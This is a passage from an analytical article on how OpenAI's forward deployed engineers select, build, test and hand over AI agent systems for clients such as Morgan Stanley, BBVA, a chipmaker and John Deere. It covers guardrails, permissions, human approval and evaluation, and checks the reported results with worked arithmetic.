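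The test is good for eliminating hopeless ideas in an afternoon, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time has only a 1% chance of scoring seven or more. But committing a team for a year requires much more evidence. For the farm-equipment maker John Deere, OpenAI says its engineers reviewed hundreds of real examples with experts in the field.

### Ranking three workflows

In an invented example, a large bank has three candidate projects: drafting credit memos, reassessing the risk of existing loans every day, and answering staff questions about human resources (HR) rules. For each one, the engineers and the bank estimate the yearly value if the system works (V), the chance that it reaches production (p), and the yearly cost of the errors it would make in production (C). A system that never reaches production brings no value and makes no costly errors, so its expected yearly value is p ×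 (V − C).

| Workflow | V | p | C | p × (V − C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting credit memos | $40m | 60% | $10m | $18m |
| Reassessing risk daily | $90m | 40% | $50m | $16m |
| Answering HR questions | $3m | 90% | $0.2m | $2.5m |

The credit memos rank first when all three estimates are combined, although daily risk reassessment has the highest value and the HR tool has the best chance of success. The HR tool falls far below Jarvis's threshold. The calculation omits the cost of building each system and the chance of reusing it, both of which would count under OpenAI's guide.

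The order of the first two depends heavily on a guess about how often credit memos contain a serious error that nobody catches. The $10 million for these errors assumes a rate of 1% across 50,000 memos a year and an average loss of $20,000 per error. If the true rate is 2%, the errors cost $20 million, the memos are worth only $12 million, and daily risk reassessment comes first.

Ten memos are too few to distinguish a serious error rate of 1% from one of 2%. A test of that size would show no serious errors 90% of the time at the lower rate and 82% of the time at the higher one. The bank would need to check about a thousand memos to tell the two rates apart reliably. The engineers also can't use a score of seven out of ten as p, because the score only estimates how often the model gets a memo right, while p also depends on whether the data is available, the analysts trust the drafts and the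 executive who wanted the system is still there in a year.

### When the seller makes the diagnosis

The firm that identifies a client's problems also sells the solutions, so the client is unlikely to get a neutral comparison of suppliers. A more basic problem is that the engineers look for places where AI can create value, so they could easily miss solutions that don't need it. For example, the bank might get its missing tax returns by making them compulsory on the application form, which would cost almost nothing.

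The engineers also have an incentive to build something, since OpenAI's London advert ties their success partly to adoption. An engineer who advises a client to build nothing may save it millions, but leaves no system for it to adopt. OpenAI also gains when clients use its models more. Fournier says OpenAI proposed more frequent credit checks to BBVA. These may well have been better for the bank, but they also meant running OpenAI's models far more often.

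The internal team's interest in learning adds another bias, toward workflows that would teach OpenAI the most, which are not necessarily those that would help the client most. OpenAI's job advert *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes clients as "design partners" whose experience OpenAI turns into software and repeatable patterns.

OpenAI also has reasons to be honest. It has far fewer engineers than potential clients, so a worthless project ties up a team that could have succeeded elsewhere, and a public failure at a large bank would make the next bank harder to win as a client. These pressures discourage OpenAI from choosing projects that will fail. They do much less to discourage projects that work but cost more than a simpler solution, because the client would still use the system and OpenAI could still count it as a success.

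Consultancies that sell both advice and installation have the same conflict of interest, and clients can use the same precautions. The client's finance staff can measure what the current workflow costs before the engineers arrive, so that the seller does not set the baseline. The client can also require at least one option without AI on the shortlist. It can pay for the diagnostic separately, so that it can take the findings to another firm.

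## How workflows and systems are rebuilt around a model

Once the client and the engineers have chosen a workflow, they have to rebuild it. OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that its engineers would redesign "organizational infrastructure and critical workflows" around AI. It did not define organisational infrastructure, but the term seems to mean an organisation's procedures, data, permissions and division of responsibility, because OpenAI also wrote that the engineers would connect models to the client's "data, tools, controls, and business processes".

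At the bank in the loan-file example, all of these would change. The analyst would start from a draft memo instead of a spreadsheet. Someone would have to write down the lending rules that experienced staff know from memory. The bank would have to decide which files the model may open and who is responsible for a memo that no employee wrote. The servers might stay where they are. OpenAI (2026) promised when it introduced Frontier, its platform for AI agents, that clients could keep their existing data and applications in place.

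### The layers of a deployed system

The table follows a credit memo through the layers of such a system. Logging runs alongside all the others.

| Layer | What enters | What leaves | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data connections | A request for a borrower's accounts | The accounts, as stored | The connection returns last year's file |
| Translation | Raw records and documents | Facts with a business meaning, such as the borrower's total debt | Two databases define "borrower" differently, so the total omits a subsidiary |
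| Orchestration | A task, such as preparing a memo | A series of steps and their results | An early mistake carries through to the memo |
| Tools | An instruction, such as "calculate the debt ratio" | A result, or a change in another system | The model picks the wrong tool or supplies the wrong figures |
| Fixed rules | A proposed memo or action | Permission or refusal | The rule is out of date or has a gap |
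| Logging | Each step and its result | A record that staff can search | The record omits the file that caused the error |
| Human approval | A proposed action and the evidence for it | A yes or a no | The reviewer approves without reading |

Data connections are the most standardised layer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for linking models to outside data and tools. According to ZenML's *Forward Deployed Engineering*, OpenAI's engineers treat it as a starting point and write more logic on top of it. For example, a connector can fetch a row from a loan database, but the row may contain only a status code of 7, and the model also needs the information that 7 means the borrower has postponed repayments.

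Companies have often copied their data into one central store before analysing it. Jarvis questions whether they still need to, because a model can write a separate query for each system. Leaving the data in place spares the client a long migration, but every answer then depends on old databases responding quickly enough.

FDEs spend most of their time on the translation layer, which tells the model what the data means and when to combine sources. ZenML gives the example of combining a data warehouse with documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. At the bank, the warehouse might show that a borrower has missed three payments, while a letter in SharePoint shows that the bank agreed to the delay. A memo based on the warehouse alone would describe a reliable customer as a bad risk. The analysts know to look for such letters, but probably nobody has written the rule down. The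 engineers have to learn it by sitting with the analysts, which would explain why this layer takes so long.

OpenAI offers a version of this layer as part of its Frontier product and calls it a "semantic layer for the enterprise". All of a client's agents use the same definitions, so engineers don't have to define status code 7 again for each new agent. However, an error in a shared definition affects every agent that uses it.

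In one of OpenAI's examples for Frontier, agents at an unnamed client combine simulation logs, internal documents and code to work out why a hardware test failed. OpenAI says this cut the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes. It also says that millions of tests failed and that engineers spent thousands of hours a year looking for causes. At four hours per failure, 8,000 hours would cover only 2,000 failures, so the engineers must have been investigating only a tiny share by hand. The agents may be most useful for the failures that nobody had time to examine, but OpenAI gives no figure for those.

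Orchestration means deciding which step comes next and passing results along. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes running multi-step work reliably across real systems as harder for agents than reasoning. Simple arithmetic supports this. At the European semiconductor company where OpenAI's engineers worked on chip verification, an expert tracing a bug takes about 20 separate actions. If an agent gets each action right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, it completes all 20 correctly in only two cases out of three:

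0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

The real figure could be better, because an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, and tools make this easier. At first, the semiconductor agent only investigated bugs and wrote reports on them. When the engineers let it attempt repairs, they found that it also needed an environment to run its code and check whether the repair worked.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has built-in logs, called traces, that cover prompts, tool calls, approvals and handoffs between agents, according to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*. If a borrower disputes a loan refusal, a good trace can show the bank that the agent read the 2024 accounts instead of the 2025 ones. The trace will also contain parts of those accounts, so the bank has to restrict access to its logs as carefully as to the loan files.

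### A carmaker's supply chain

The most detailed public example of how these layers fit together is a system OpenAI's engineers built for a carmaker in the Asia-Pacific region. When a tariff changed or a supplier failed, staff in manufacturing, logistics and procurement used to take hours or days to work out a response through phone calls and meetings. The engineers built a data layer that let a model query all three departments' systems without moving the data.

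ZenML describes a demonstration in which South Korea imposes a hypothetical 25% tariff on goods from China. The model queries the databases and explains which costs rise, with a map and detailed tables so that staff can check the figures. It then looks for a better combination of factories and suppliers. The engineers gave it a simulator for this instead of having it calculate the best plan itself. The model chooses settings, runs five scenarios and recommends the one with the best balance of cost and delivery time. In production it might run hundreds or thousands of scenarios.

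Ordinary code checks every plan against rules that the model cannot override. The carmaker must have at least two suppliers for critical parts such as tyres, parts must arrive within the required time, and every material must have a source.

An invented example shows why the engineers did not trust the model with these rules. A South Korean factory buys a million tyres a year, 80% from a Chinese supplier at $40 each and 20% from a Vietnamese supplier at $46, for a total of $41.2 million. A 25% tariff raises the Chinese price to $50 and the total to $49.2 million. Buying 80% from Vietnam and 20% from China instead lowers the total to $46.8 million. Buying every tyre from Vietnam would lower it to $46 million but leave the factory with one supplier.

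If the engineers had only told the model to keep two suppliers, and 99% of its plans did so, a demonstration with five plans would have about a 5% chance of including one that broke the rule, while a run of 1,000 would include about ten. Those ten would tend to rank near the top because dropping a supplier saves money. A search for the cheapest plan therefore tends to select the model's mistakes, and this becomes more likely as the number of plans grows. A check in ordinary code removes all ten before the ranking.

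However, the code enforces only the rules someone has written. A plan to buy 999,999 tyres from Vietnam and one from China satisfies a rule requiring two suppliers, and costs four dollars more than the forbidden single-supplier plan. The engineers would need to ask the purchasing staff what the rule is for and add a minimum share for each supplier. They would also need a procedure for emergencies. If a flood closes every tyre factory but one, no plan will pass, and someone must have the authority to waive the rule.

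For a problem this well defined, a conventional optimisation program would find the cheapest permitted plan more reliably than a model trying scenarios. The model is more useful for tasks that nobody has reduced to equations, such as finding the relevant contracts or explaining the trade-off to a manager. ZenML reports no measured savings for the carmaker, so the project is better evidence of how OpenAI's engineers design a system than of what the system achieved.

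### Checks that rely on a model

OpenAI uses the word "guardrail" for some checks that are less certain than the carmaker's rules. The main example in its developer guide *Guardrails and human review* is a customer-service agent that should not do mathematics homework. Ordinary code always blocks a request that a second model judges to be homework, but the second model can misjudge the request.

The reviewing agents in BBVA's credit-risk tool are also models that check models. Model reviewers can catch errors that no fixed rule describes, such as a memo that omits an obvious risk. But they can't guarantee anything, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent it reviews may miss the same errors.

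A check can miss an error if it runs at the wrong step. OpenAI warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. Suppose one agent at the bank reads the analyst's request, another updates the customer's record and a third writes the memo. Checks on the request and the memo would both miss a wrong entry in the customer's record. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check next to the tool that makes the change.

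Developers can also run an input guardrail alongside the main agent, which saves time, but the agent may then start work before the check finishes. That is harmless if the agent is only reading files, but risky if it can send a payment.

### Moving old applications to new languages in Japan

In the Japanese migration project that Jarvis described to Ojstersek, the model produces software. The work apparently includes converting programs from COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, into Java.

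An FDE there switches between questioning the payments team, turning the answers into tests and writing migration code. Because the engineers are on site most of the time, they can go back to the team when a test gives an odd result.

The tests matter because translated code can run without errors and still give different answers. COBOL, for instance, drops extra decimal places unless the programmer specifies rounding, so interest of $2.678 becomes $2.67. A Java version that rounds to the nearest cent gives $2.68. Across ten million such calculations, an average difference of half a cent would add up to about $50,000, and the accounts would no longer balance. An engineer can catch this by running both programs on the same past payments and comparing the results.

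That comparison can't show which differences are errors. An old application may contain a workaround for a branch that closed in 1998, and the engineers would have to reproduce it if the test required identical output. Only the payments team can say whether anyone still needs the workaround.

Jarvis said the model in use kept making simple mistakes, and the engineers told OpenAI's researchers which kinds of COBOL-to-Java task caused trouble. The design in Japan limits the harm from such mistakes because the model does its work once and produces ordinary code, which people can read and test before any payment depends on it. At the carmaker, the model takes part in each new decision, so the fixed rules have to work every time. The project in Japan was still under way in August 2026, and Jarvis gave no results.

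### Which permissions an agent receives

An agent needs access to systems that the client built for people. In Frontier, each agent has its own identity, with explicit permissions. The same access system covers employees and agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions*. The bank can therefore cut off an agent as it would close a departing employee's account, and its logs can distinguish the agent's actions from the analyst's.

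Giving the agent its own identity also creates a risk. An agent that serves every analyst needs access to every loan file, including files that some analysts are not allowed to see. If an analyst who is barred from a relative's file asks the agent to summarise it, and the system checks only the agent's permissions, the agent will summarise it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The usual remedy is to limit each request to files that both the agent and the person asking are allowed to open. OpenAI did not explain in its Frontier announcement how the platform handles this.

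Clients can also keep agents under the controls they already have. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* describes a service, built jointly by Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, that runs agents inside AWS under the client's existing identities and permissions. It was in public preview at the start of December 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). The client doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions, but the existing ones may be too broad for an agent. An analyst with access to 10,000 old files might only ever open a few hundred, while an agent with the same access could search them all in an afternoon.

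OpenAI is also giving agents to organisations that have no forward deployed engineers. In September 2026 it launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work in the applications a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before an agent acts. By 2 December dots were "enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A client's staff may therefore have agents running before any engineer has mapped what those agents should be able to access.

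### Who can stop an agent

In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can mark a tool, such as one that cancels an order, as needing approval. When the model tries to use the tool, the run pauses before anything happens. The client's application saves the state of the run and presents the request. Once someone has approved or rejected it, the same run continues from where it paused, even if the decision took days.

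OpenAI calls this pause for approval human review, but under its guide "a person or policy" can decide, and a policy can be software. The guide's sample program approves every request in a loop. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but a developer who copied it would have no human review.

The pause also covers only the tools that a developer has marked. To stop an agent that is doing something unexpected with an unmarked tool, the client needs another method, such as suspending the agent's identity, and should decide before launch who may use it outside working hours. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the system refuse an action if the reviewer does not respond in time. The same default would suit bank payments, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

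Reviewers need enough time to read a memo closely and disagree with it. If the bank produces 50,000 credit memos a year, it has to review about 200 each working day. At 15 minutes each, that takes 50 hours a day, the full-time work of more than six people. If the bank assigns only two, they will have to approve most memos after a glance. It would do better to have them read the memos for large or unusual loans properly and use fixed rules and random samples to check the rest.

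### Who answers for an error

OpenAI makes its engineers responsible for designing these controls. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer (FDE), Healthcare*, a job advert for San Francisco, puts the engineer in charge of the whole technical solution. That includes who may use the system, whether its actions can be audited, how people review its output and whom they alert when something goes wrong. The engineer also defines the conditions for launch.

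The engineer is responsible for building the system properly, but this does not make them answerable for each decision afterwards. OpenAI's internal team does not provide long-term operational support, so the client or a partner will be running the system when most of its errors occur. Banking regulators generally hold a bank responsible for work it outsources, regardless of how its contract with the supplier divides the cost.

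If the system misreads a balance sheet and the bank makes a bad loan, the fault could lie with the model, a definition in the translation layer, a fixed rule that the lending department failed to update, or the credit officer who approved the memo. The credit officer is the easiest to blame because their name is on the approval, but an officer with two minutes per memo had little chance of catching the error. A fair arrangement would give each layer a named owner at the client before launch, with the authority to change that layer. For example, the head of lending might own the rules and the data department the definitions.

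### How staff roles change

Giving departments this kind of ownership can mean reorganising them. Jarvis told Md Nur that one semiconductor company had begun with a central team for AI productivity and later moved its engineers into individual business areas. Each AI product could then get the tuning and testing its users needed. The disadvantage, which Jarvis did not discuss, is that engineers in separate areas may build the same connections and checks several times.

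Workers' jobs change too. At the European semiconductor company, engineers used to arrive each morning to hundreds of bugs from overnight tests. OpenAI wants them to find most of the bugs already fixed and the hardest ones documented, so they can spend their time on new code. They will still have to review the fixes. *The future of the firm*, an essay by Asirvatham and Mokski, leaves open whether such changes give workers more or less control over their jobs. Both work at OpenAI but wrote the essay in their own names.

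If the bank's analysts can choose which drafts to challenge and get a faulty rule changed, they would have more influence over lending than they had when they were copying figures, but they would have less if they must clear 60 drafts a day. A junior analyst who has never written a memo unaided will also find it harder to notice what is missing from one, so the bank may want its trainees to keep writing some memos themselves.

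## How a pilot becomes a lasting system

A rebuilt workflow can look finished months before it is reliable enough to use. In 2023, OpenAI worked with Morgan Stanley on an assistant for the bank's financial advisers. The main parts were running within six to eight weeks, according to ZenML's summary of the interview with Jarvis, but the advisers didn't trust the assistant enough to use it until after about four more months of piloting, most of which was spent testing and correcting it. OpenAI's forward deployed engineers now usually work this way, and call it "eval-driven development".

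### Evaluation-driven development

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that scores a system's output against examples that experts have judged. In evaluation-driven development, engineers write these tests early and use the scores to decide what to fix and when to let more people use the system.

At the bank in the loan-file example, the engineers would start by collecting real cases, perhaps 300 past applications. The sample should include awkward ones, such as a borrower with two companies or a set of scanned accounts with a page missing. A system tested only on tidy files may score well and then fail in its first week of use.

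Experts then label the cases, because engineers often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025) gives an example from Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's generative AI team. Her team asked an early version of the system how to open a client account and got a list of steps. "The answer looked good to me, but I wasn't a financial advisor," she said. She couldn't tell whether a critical step was missing, so the team brought in advisers and their support staff to rate the answers.

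For longer tasks, experts can label the steps as well as the result. At the European chipmaker, they helped OpenAI's engineers record the sequence of checks a person makes when tracing a bug. Labels like these let the engineers see at which check a failed agent went wrong.

Scoring requires a definition of success. A bank has to decide, for example, whether a credit memo is accurate if every figure is right but it leaves out a lawsuit against the borrower. Morgan Stanley also tried to score answers automatically, running a thousand questions and using cosine similarity, a mathematical measure of how alike two texts are. Elliott said the team learned "literally" nothing from this. She did not explain why, but one reason may be that texts with opposite meanings can score as very similar, such as "the borrower can repay" and "the borrower cannot repay."

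The engineers next sort the failures by cause. Morgan Stanley's testers marked whether an answer was wrong, incomplete or invented, and whether it cited the right source. Many failures were search problems, in which the assistant had found the wrong document, and a better model would not have fixed them.

A repair can also break something that used to work, so Morgan Stanley picked 500 questions and reran them whenever it wanted to change the system, a practice known as regression testing. If a change lowered the score from 80% to 78%, 30 answers might have gone from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Chance could easily produce that difference if answers vary a little from run to run, so the team would learn more by reading the 30 new failures than by debating the two-point drop.

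Engineers who keep fixing the same failures can end up with a system that handles the test cases and little else. The usual precaution is to set some cases aside, so the bank might keep 100 of its 300 files from the engineers until they think the system is ready.

If the scores remain good, the client expands use in stages, starting with output that a person will check anyway. Launch also depends on response time and cost. Thomas Li, an engineer at OpenAI, described on OpenAI's forum the intense sprints about a month before a system goes live, when the team works on both, along with evaluations.

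Testing continues after launch because live questions differ from the ones in the test set. Elliott said Morgan Stanley might review a hundred real exchanges a day. Annotators grade whether each answer was accurate and complete, and whether the assistant could have used a better article. If they start to see many outdated articles, the rule that filters by date has probably stopped working.

A daily sample of that size will catch a serious breakdown but not a slow decline. If the assistant's true accuracy is 80%, a day's score will usually fall anywhere between 72% and 88% by chance. Combining five days of samples narrows the range to about 76.5% to 83.5%. Morgan Stanley also uses AI graders, which Elliott said could look at 5,000 exchanges in a day. A sample that large nearly eliminates chance variation, but it doesn't correct for a grader that is too lenient, so people still have to check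 the grades.

### Why long tasks are hard

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time sounds reliable. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result, it finishes only about 36% of its tasks correctly:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

To finish 90% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time:

0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.995

| Success per step | 5-step task | 20-step task |
| --- | --- | --- |
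| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose an agent handles nine bugs out of ten perfectly, but misreads the tenth and gets half its steps wrong. It still averages 95% per step, yet it finishes 90% of its tasks. Engineers therefore need to score whole tasks as well as single steps.

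Judging by the table, one remedy is to shorten the task. If a person checks the agent's work after five steps, 77% will be sound at that point, compared with 36% at the end, and the person can correct the rest before the mistakes spread.

The agent can also catch its own mistakes. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right, and a test detects nine out of ten of its mistakes, which it then corrects. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the agent finishes 90% of its 20-step tasks without any improvement in the model. This is probably why it mattered so much to give the chipmaker's agent somewhere to run its own code.

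Proving that an agent has reached 99.5% is slow. To be 95% confident of it, again assuming that errors are independent, the engineers would need to see about 600 steps in a row without a mistake, or 30 complete tasks. If the agent makes even one error, they need to test many more steps. Gaining and verifying the last few points of reliability can easily take longer than building the first version.

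### Morgan Stanley's assistant

Morgan Stanley had tried for years to automate answers to its advisers' questions. Its staff had written 10,000 standard answers, but Elliott said the older virtual assistants could handle only 10 to 20% of what people asked. The new system searched the bank's procedures and research reports and had a model write an answer from what it found. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is now common, but at the time the engineers had to work out for themselves how to tune the search.

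An early test helped persuade the bank's leaders. The team gave the assistant and a human expert an hour each to answer 25 questions. Only the assistant finished, and Elliott said its answers were much better. The test was a reasonable check of whether the tool could help a busy adviser, but a weak one of quality, because it used a single expert and a time limit that favoured the faster party.

Elliott remembers the pilot lasting nine months, not four, and dates the first proof of concept to September 2022. She and Jarvis may be counting from different points, since the bank experimented with an older model before it deployed GPT-4. Both describe months of piloting before the wider launch.

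The best-known result is how widely Morgan Stanley's advisers adopted the tool. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* reports that over 98% of adviser teams have adopted it, while OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise* reports that 98% of advisers use it every day. These figures could describe very different levels of adoption. If teams had four members and each adviser had a 62% chance of being a user, about 98% of teams would include at least one user.

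Jarvis also reported that advisers' use of research reports tripled. OpenAI says that "access to documents" rose from 20% to 80%, but doesn't define the term. The 20% is close to the share of questions that the old assistants could answer, so the two figures may measure the same thing. None of these figures measures how often the assistant is right or what clients gained. But advisers can ignore a bad tool, so their continued use of this one is good evidence that it saves them time.

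Morgan Stanley's case predates OpenAI's FDE team by about two years, and an assistant that finds and summarises documents is much easier to make reliable than an agent that takes 20 steps on its own.

### The chipmaker's debugging agent

The European chipmaker's agent is that harder kind of system. OpenAI's engineers started from a copy of Codex, the company's coding agent, and added detailed logging so they could score each stage of its work. The team let the agent move from reporting bugs to proposing fixes only once people trusted its analysis. An engineer could accept or reject each fix.

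In November 2025, Jarvis said the divisions using it had become 20 to 30% more efficient. The target was 50%, across ten uses of AI covering the company's whole design process. The engineers hoped that by mid-2026 the agent would resolve most overnight test failures by itself.

Jarvis did not say how the company measured efficiency. If efficiency means working time saved, the target is demanding. The engineers spent 70 to 80% of their time on bugs and compatibility, so saving a quarter of all their time would mean cutting that work by about a third. Saving half would mean cutting it by about two-thirds, unless the other uses of AI saved much time too.

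It is unclear whether the company reached its target. In 2026 Jarvis told Md Nur about a "global semiconductor design company" where an AI assistant had cut the time to find and fix bugs from weeks to a few days. Another tool there cut the time for a design optimisation from several days to one night. Like the earlier description, this one covers design, verification and performance, so it may well be the same client at a later stage, with 23 uses identified instead of ten. But Jarvis gave no overall efficiency figure this time and did not mention the overnight failures.

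The newer results can't replace that figure. Cutting a workflow from six weeks to a day greatly helps the people who run it, but does little for the company as a whole if they run it only twice a year. OpenAI is still investing in this field. Its job advert *Design Verification, Forward Deployed Engineering* describes work with several leading semiconductor companies and the aim of turning early projects into reusable evaluation practices. The advert suggests there is demand for this work, but it isn't evidence of a 50% gain.

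### BBVA's credit-risk tool

The new design for BBVA's tool included agents that check other agents. To raise accuracy by themselves from under 60% to 80%, the figures 赵 reported, these checkers would have to find and correct at least half of the errors, even if they never made a correct answer wrong. If they also made one in 20 correct answers wrong, they would have to correct about 58% of the errors.

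The model was also getting better, so the checkers probably did not cause all of the improvement. BBVA could measure their effect by running the same cases through the current system with the checkers switched off.

The 80% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the bank counted. If 97 borrowers in 100 repay their loans, a tool that calls every borrower safe is 97% accurate but useless for finding the three who don't. BBVA presumably measured something else, perhaps how often the tool's assessment matched an expert's. Even then, the bank would need to know whether the tool more often missed borrowers in trouble or flagged sound ones, because missing a borrower in trouble usually costs more than an extra review.

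BBVA has people who could answer these questions. *AI Evaluation in the Age of Agents* (BBVA AI Factory, 2026) describes how the bank evaluates whether the agents behind Blue, its virtual assistant for customers, make accurate decisions and give suitable replies.

BBVA has a financial interest in the Deployment Company's success because it is an investor as well as a client. Cleary Gottlieb's *BBVA’s Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026), a notice from the bank's law firm, confirms the investment without giving the amount. OpenAI says BBVA is also rolling out ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 employees. These ties don't make the 80% figure false, but BBVA is not an independent source for it.

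### John Deere and the 70% figure

OpenAI says its engineers worked with John Deere on AI recommendations for farmers, and that Deere then helped farmers cut their use of chemicals "by up to 70%". Most of that saving comes from See & Spray, a sprayer that uses 36 cameras and a different machine-learning system to recognise weeds and spray only those. In OpenAI's *AI helps John Deere transform agriculture* (2025), the Deere executive Justin Rose attributed the same figure to the sprayer. OpenAI's models help Deere's support staff and dealers get farmers to use it well.

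The recommendations could still increase the savings. Rose described a system that detects when a sprayer has gone back to covering the whole field and suggests that the boom is at the wrong height or the cameras need cleaning. Suppose the sprayer saves 50% of the herbicide when the weed-detection mode is on, and a farmer uses that mode on 60% of the land, for an overall saving of 30%. If the recommendations raise the share of land to 80%, the saving rises to 40%. OpenAI's engineers could then claim credit for 10 of those 40 percentage points, with the sprayer accounting for the rest.

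Typical savings also differ from the "up to 70%" figure. Deere reported an average of 59% for 2024, according to the AI research firm Emerj. For 2025, when a wet spring brought more weeds, a Deere manager gave an average of about 50% in a report by the Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network. Iowa State University measured an average of 76% on 415 acres, with single fields ranging from 44% to 91%.

The fall from 59% to 50% shows why these projects need a control group. Anyone comparing only those two years might have concluded that the recommendations did harm, when the likelier cause was the weather. Deere has already made a controlled comparison for the sprayer itself, in field trials it commissioned in seven states. John Deere (2025) reported that soybean fields treated with See & Spray yielded an average of two bushels per acre more than fields sprayed in the ordinary way. A similar trial could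 give the recommendations to some See & Spray owners and not to others.

### What the published results leave out

| Client | Reported result | Who supplied the figure | A comparison that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morgan Stanley | Over 98% of adviser teams use the assistant | OpenAI, with executives of the bank | Time and accuracy of advisers with and without it |
| European chipmaker | 20 to 30% more efficient; target 50% | Jarvis, through ZenML | Similar divisions that receive the agent at different dates |
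| BBVA | Accuracy from under 60% to 80% | A BBVA executive, through 赵 | The same cases with and without the checking agents |
| John Deere | Up to 70% less chemical use | OpenAI | See & Spray owners with and without the recommendations |

None of the four results has a control group for the part that OpenAI's engineers worked on. Clients could often create one with little extra effort, because they introduce these systems gradually anyway. A bank with 40 branches could randomly choose 20 to get the credit tool first, then compare the two groups for six months before giving it to the rest.

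OpenAI and the clients have not published their test sets for these projects either. Banks have a good reason, since the cases contain confidential information about borrowers. They could still publish how many cases they used, who labelled them and what counted as a correct answer, which would be enough to interpret a figure like BBVA's 80%.

The costs are missing too. A 25% gain in efficiency might be worth it if it took two engineers six months, but perhaps not if it took five engineers three years. The cost should include the time of the client's own experts, who may spend hundreds of hours labelling cases instead of doing their normal work.

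Above all, OpenAI chose which clients to talk about, and there is no list of failures. Four successes out of five engagements would be a much better record than four out of 50. The published cases are good evidence that the method can work in several industries, but they show almost nothing about how often it does.

### Handover

OpenAI's internal team is organised so that its engineers make themselves unnecessary, an aim Jarvis described to Ojstersek. The team hands the system to the client's own engineers, or works alongside a partner that will take over running it, and then moves on to the next hard problem.

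The system will still need someone to maintain it, because the bank's lending rules will change, a database will get a new format, and a borrower will send accounts in an unfamiliar layout. The engineers can make themselves unnecessary only by leaving behind people who can handle these changes. Those people need the code and the logs, as well as the labelled cases and the tests, without which they can't tell whether a change has made the system better or worse.

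A client could test the handover before the engineers leave. The bank's staff might lower the maximum loan for new businesses, update the fixed rule, run all the tests and release the new version, while the engineers watch without helping. If the staff get stuck, the handover isn't finished.

A client can do much of this work itself, as Morgan Stanley does. The bank has its own team of annotators, and it turned the tests from its first assistant into a standard that its later projects could use. Elliott thought this justified the nine months, because the next team did not have to work out how large a test set should be or how to grade it. If each of the hundred daily reviews takes five minutes, reviewing alone is more than a full day's work for one person. A large bank can easily staff that, but many smaller companies would struggle to find even one employee with the time and expertise.

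For these clients the Deployment Company might have to stay longer or rely on a partner. OpenAI did not say in the launch announcement who would maintain the systems. It praised Tomoro's experience of operating AI systems as well as building them, so the Deployment Company may be able to offer maintenance that the internal team avoids. That could suit a small client, but the engineers would have less reason to make themselves unnecessary if the client pays for every month they stay.

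### Replacing the model

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised clients "durable systems" that would improve as new models arrived. A system is durable in this sense if the client can replace its model without rebuilding everything around it. By mid-2026, BBVA's tool had already moved from GPT-5.0 to GPT-5.5. The data connections, permissions, fixed rules and tests have to last through such changes.

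A new model can be better on average but worse at something important. Suppose the bank runs its 500 test questions on a new version and the score rises from 80% to 85%. The new version may have correctly answered 45 questions that the old one got wrong, but missed 20 that the old one got right. If several of those 20 involve missing a borrower's debts, the bank should keep the old version until the engineers have fixed the problem.

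The next step would be to run both versions on live applications for a few weeks, with staff seeing only the old version's memos. The bank could then move one department to the new version and keep the old one ready in case of trouble. It can do so only until the supplier withdraws the old model, so the bank needs to know that date before it starts.

The bank also has to approve new models quickly. Elliott said that nine months of testing would be impossible now, because the bank would always be behind. If a new model comes out every four months and the bank needs nine to approve one, each model will be at least two generations old by the time staff can use it. With a ready-made set of tests, the bank can safely approve models faster.

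In systems where one agent checks another's work, it is safer to replace their models one at a time. If the bank replaces the model that writes the memos and the model that checks them on the same day, the new checker may pass errors that the old one caught, and the bank won't be able to tell from the overall score which model is at fault.

Engineers also have to remove workarounds that no longer help. For example, engineers might have split long accounts into short pieces because an older model lost track of them. A newer model may be able to read the whole document, and do worse with the pieces because it can't see that a note on page 40 explains a loss on page 3. The bank would only discover this by testing the system without the workaround.

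The tests need maintenance too. Once every new model scores 99% on the bank's 300 files, the bank can no longer use them to tell which model is better. Applications from 2024 also will not contain a type of fraud that first appeared in 2026. The bank can keep the set useful by adding failures found in its daily reviews, with a credit officer labelling each one. This work costs money for as long as the system runs, and a client should budget for it before the pilot starts.

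## Where the engineers come from and who they work alongside

The Deployment Company gets its staff by buying firms, borrowing engineers from OpenAI's internal FDE team, and hiring. OpenAI announced on 11 May that the company would have about 150 experienced engineers and deployment specialists "from day one", who would come from Tomoro, a British consultancy it had agreed to buy. But regulators still had to approve the purchase, which OpenAI expected to complete "in the coming months", so those people still worked for Tomoro at launch.

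### Tomoro and Northslope

Tomoro was founded in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Launches $4 Billion Deployment Company to Embed AI Engineers*. Its engineers were therefore probably familiar with OpenAI's models before the sale, and many of its clients were probably already using them. OpenAI named three of those clients: the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. It called the work "mission-critical" but gave no results in the announcement.

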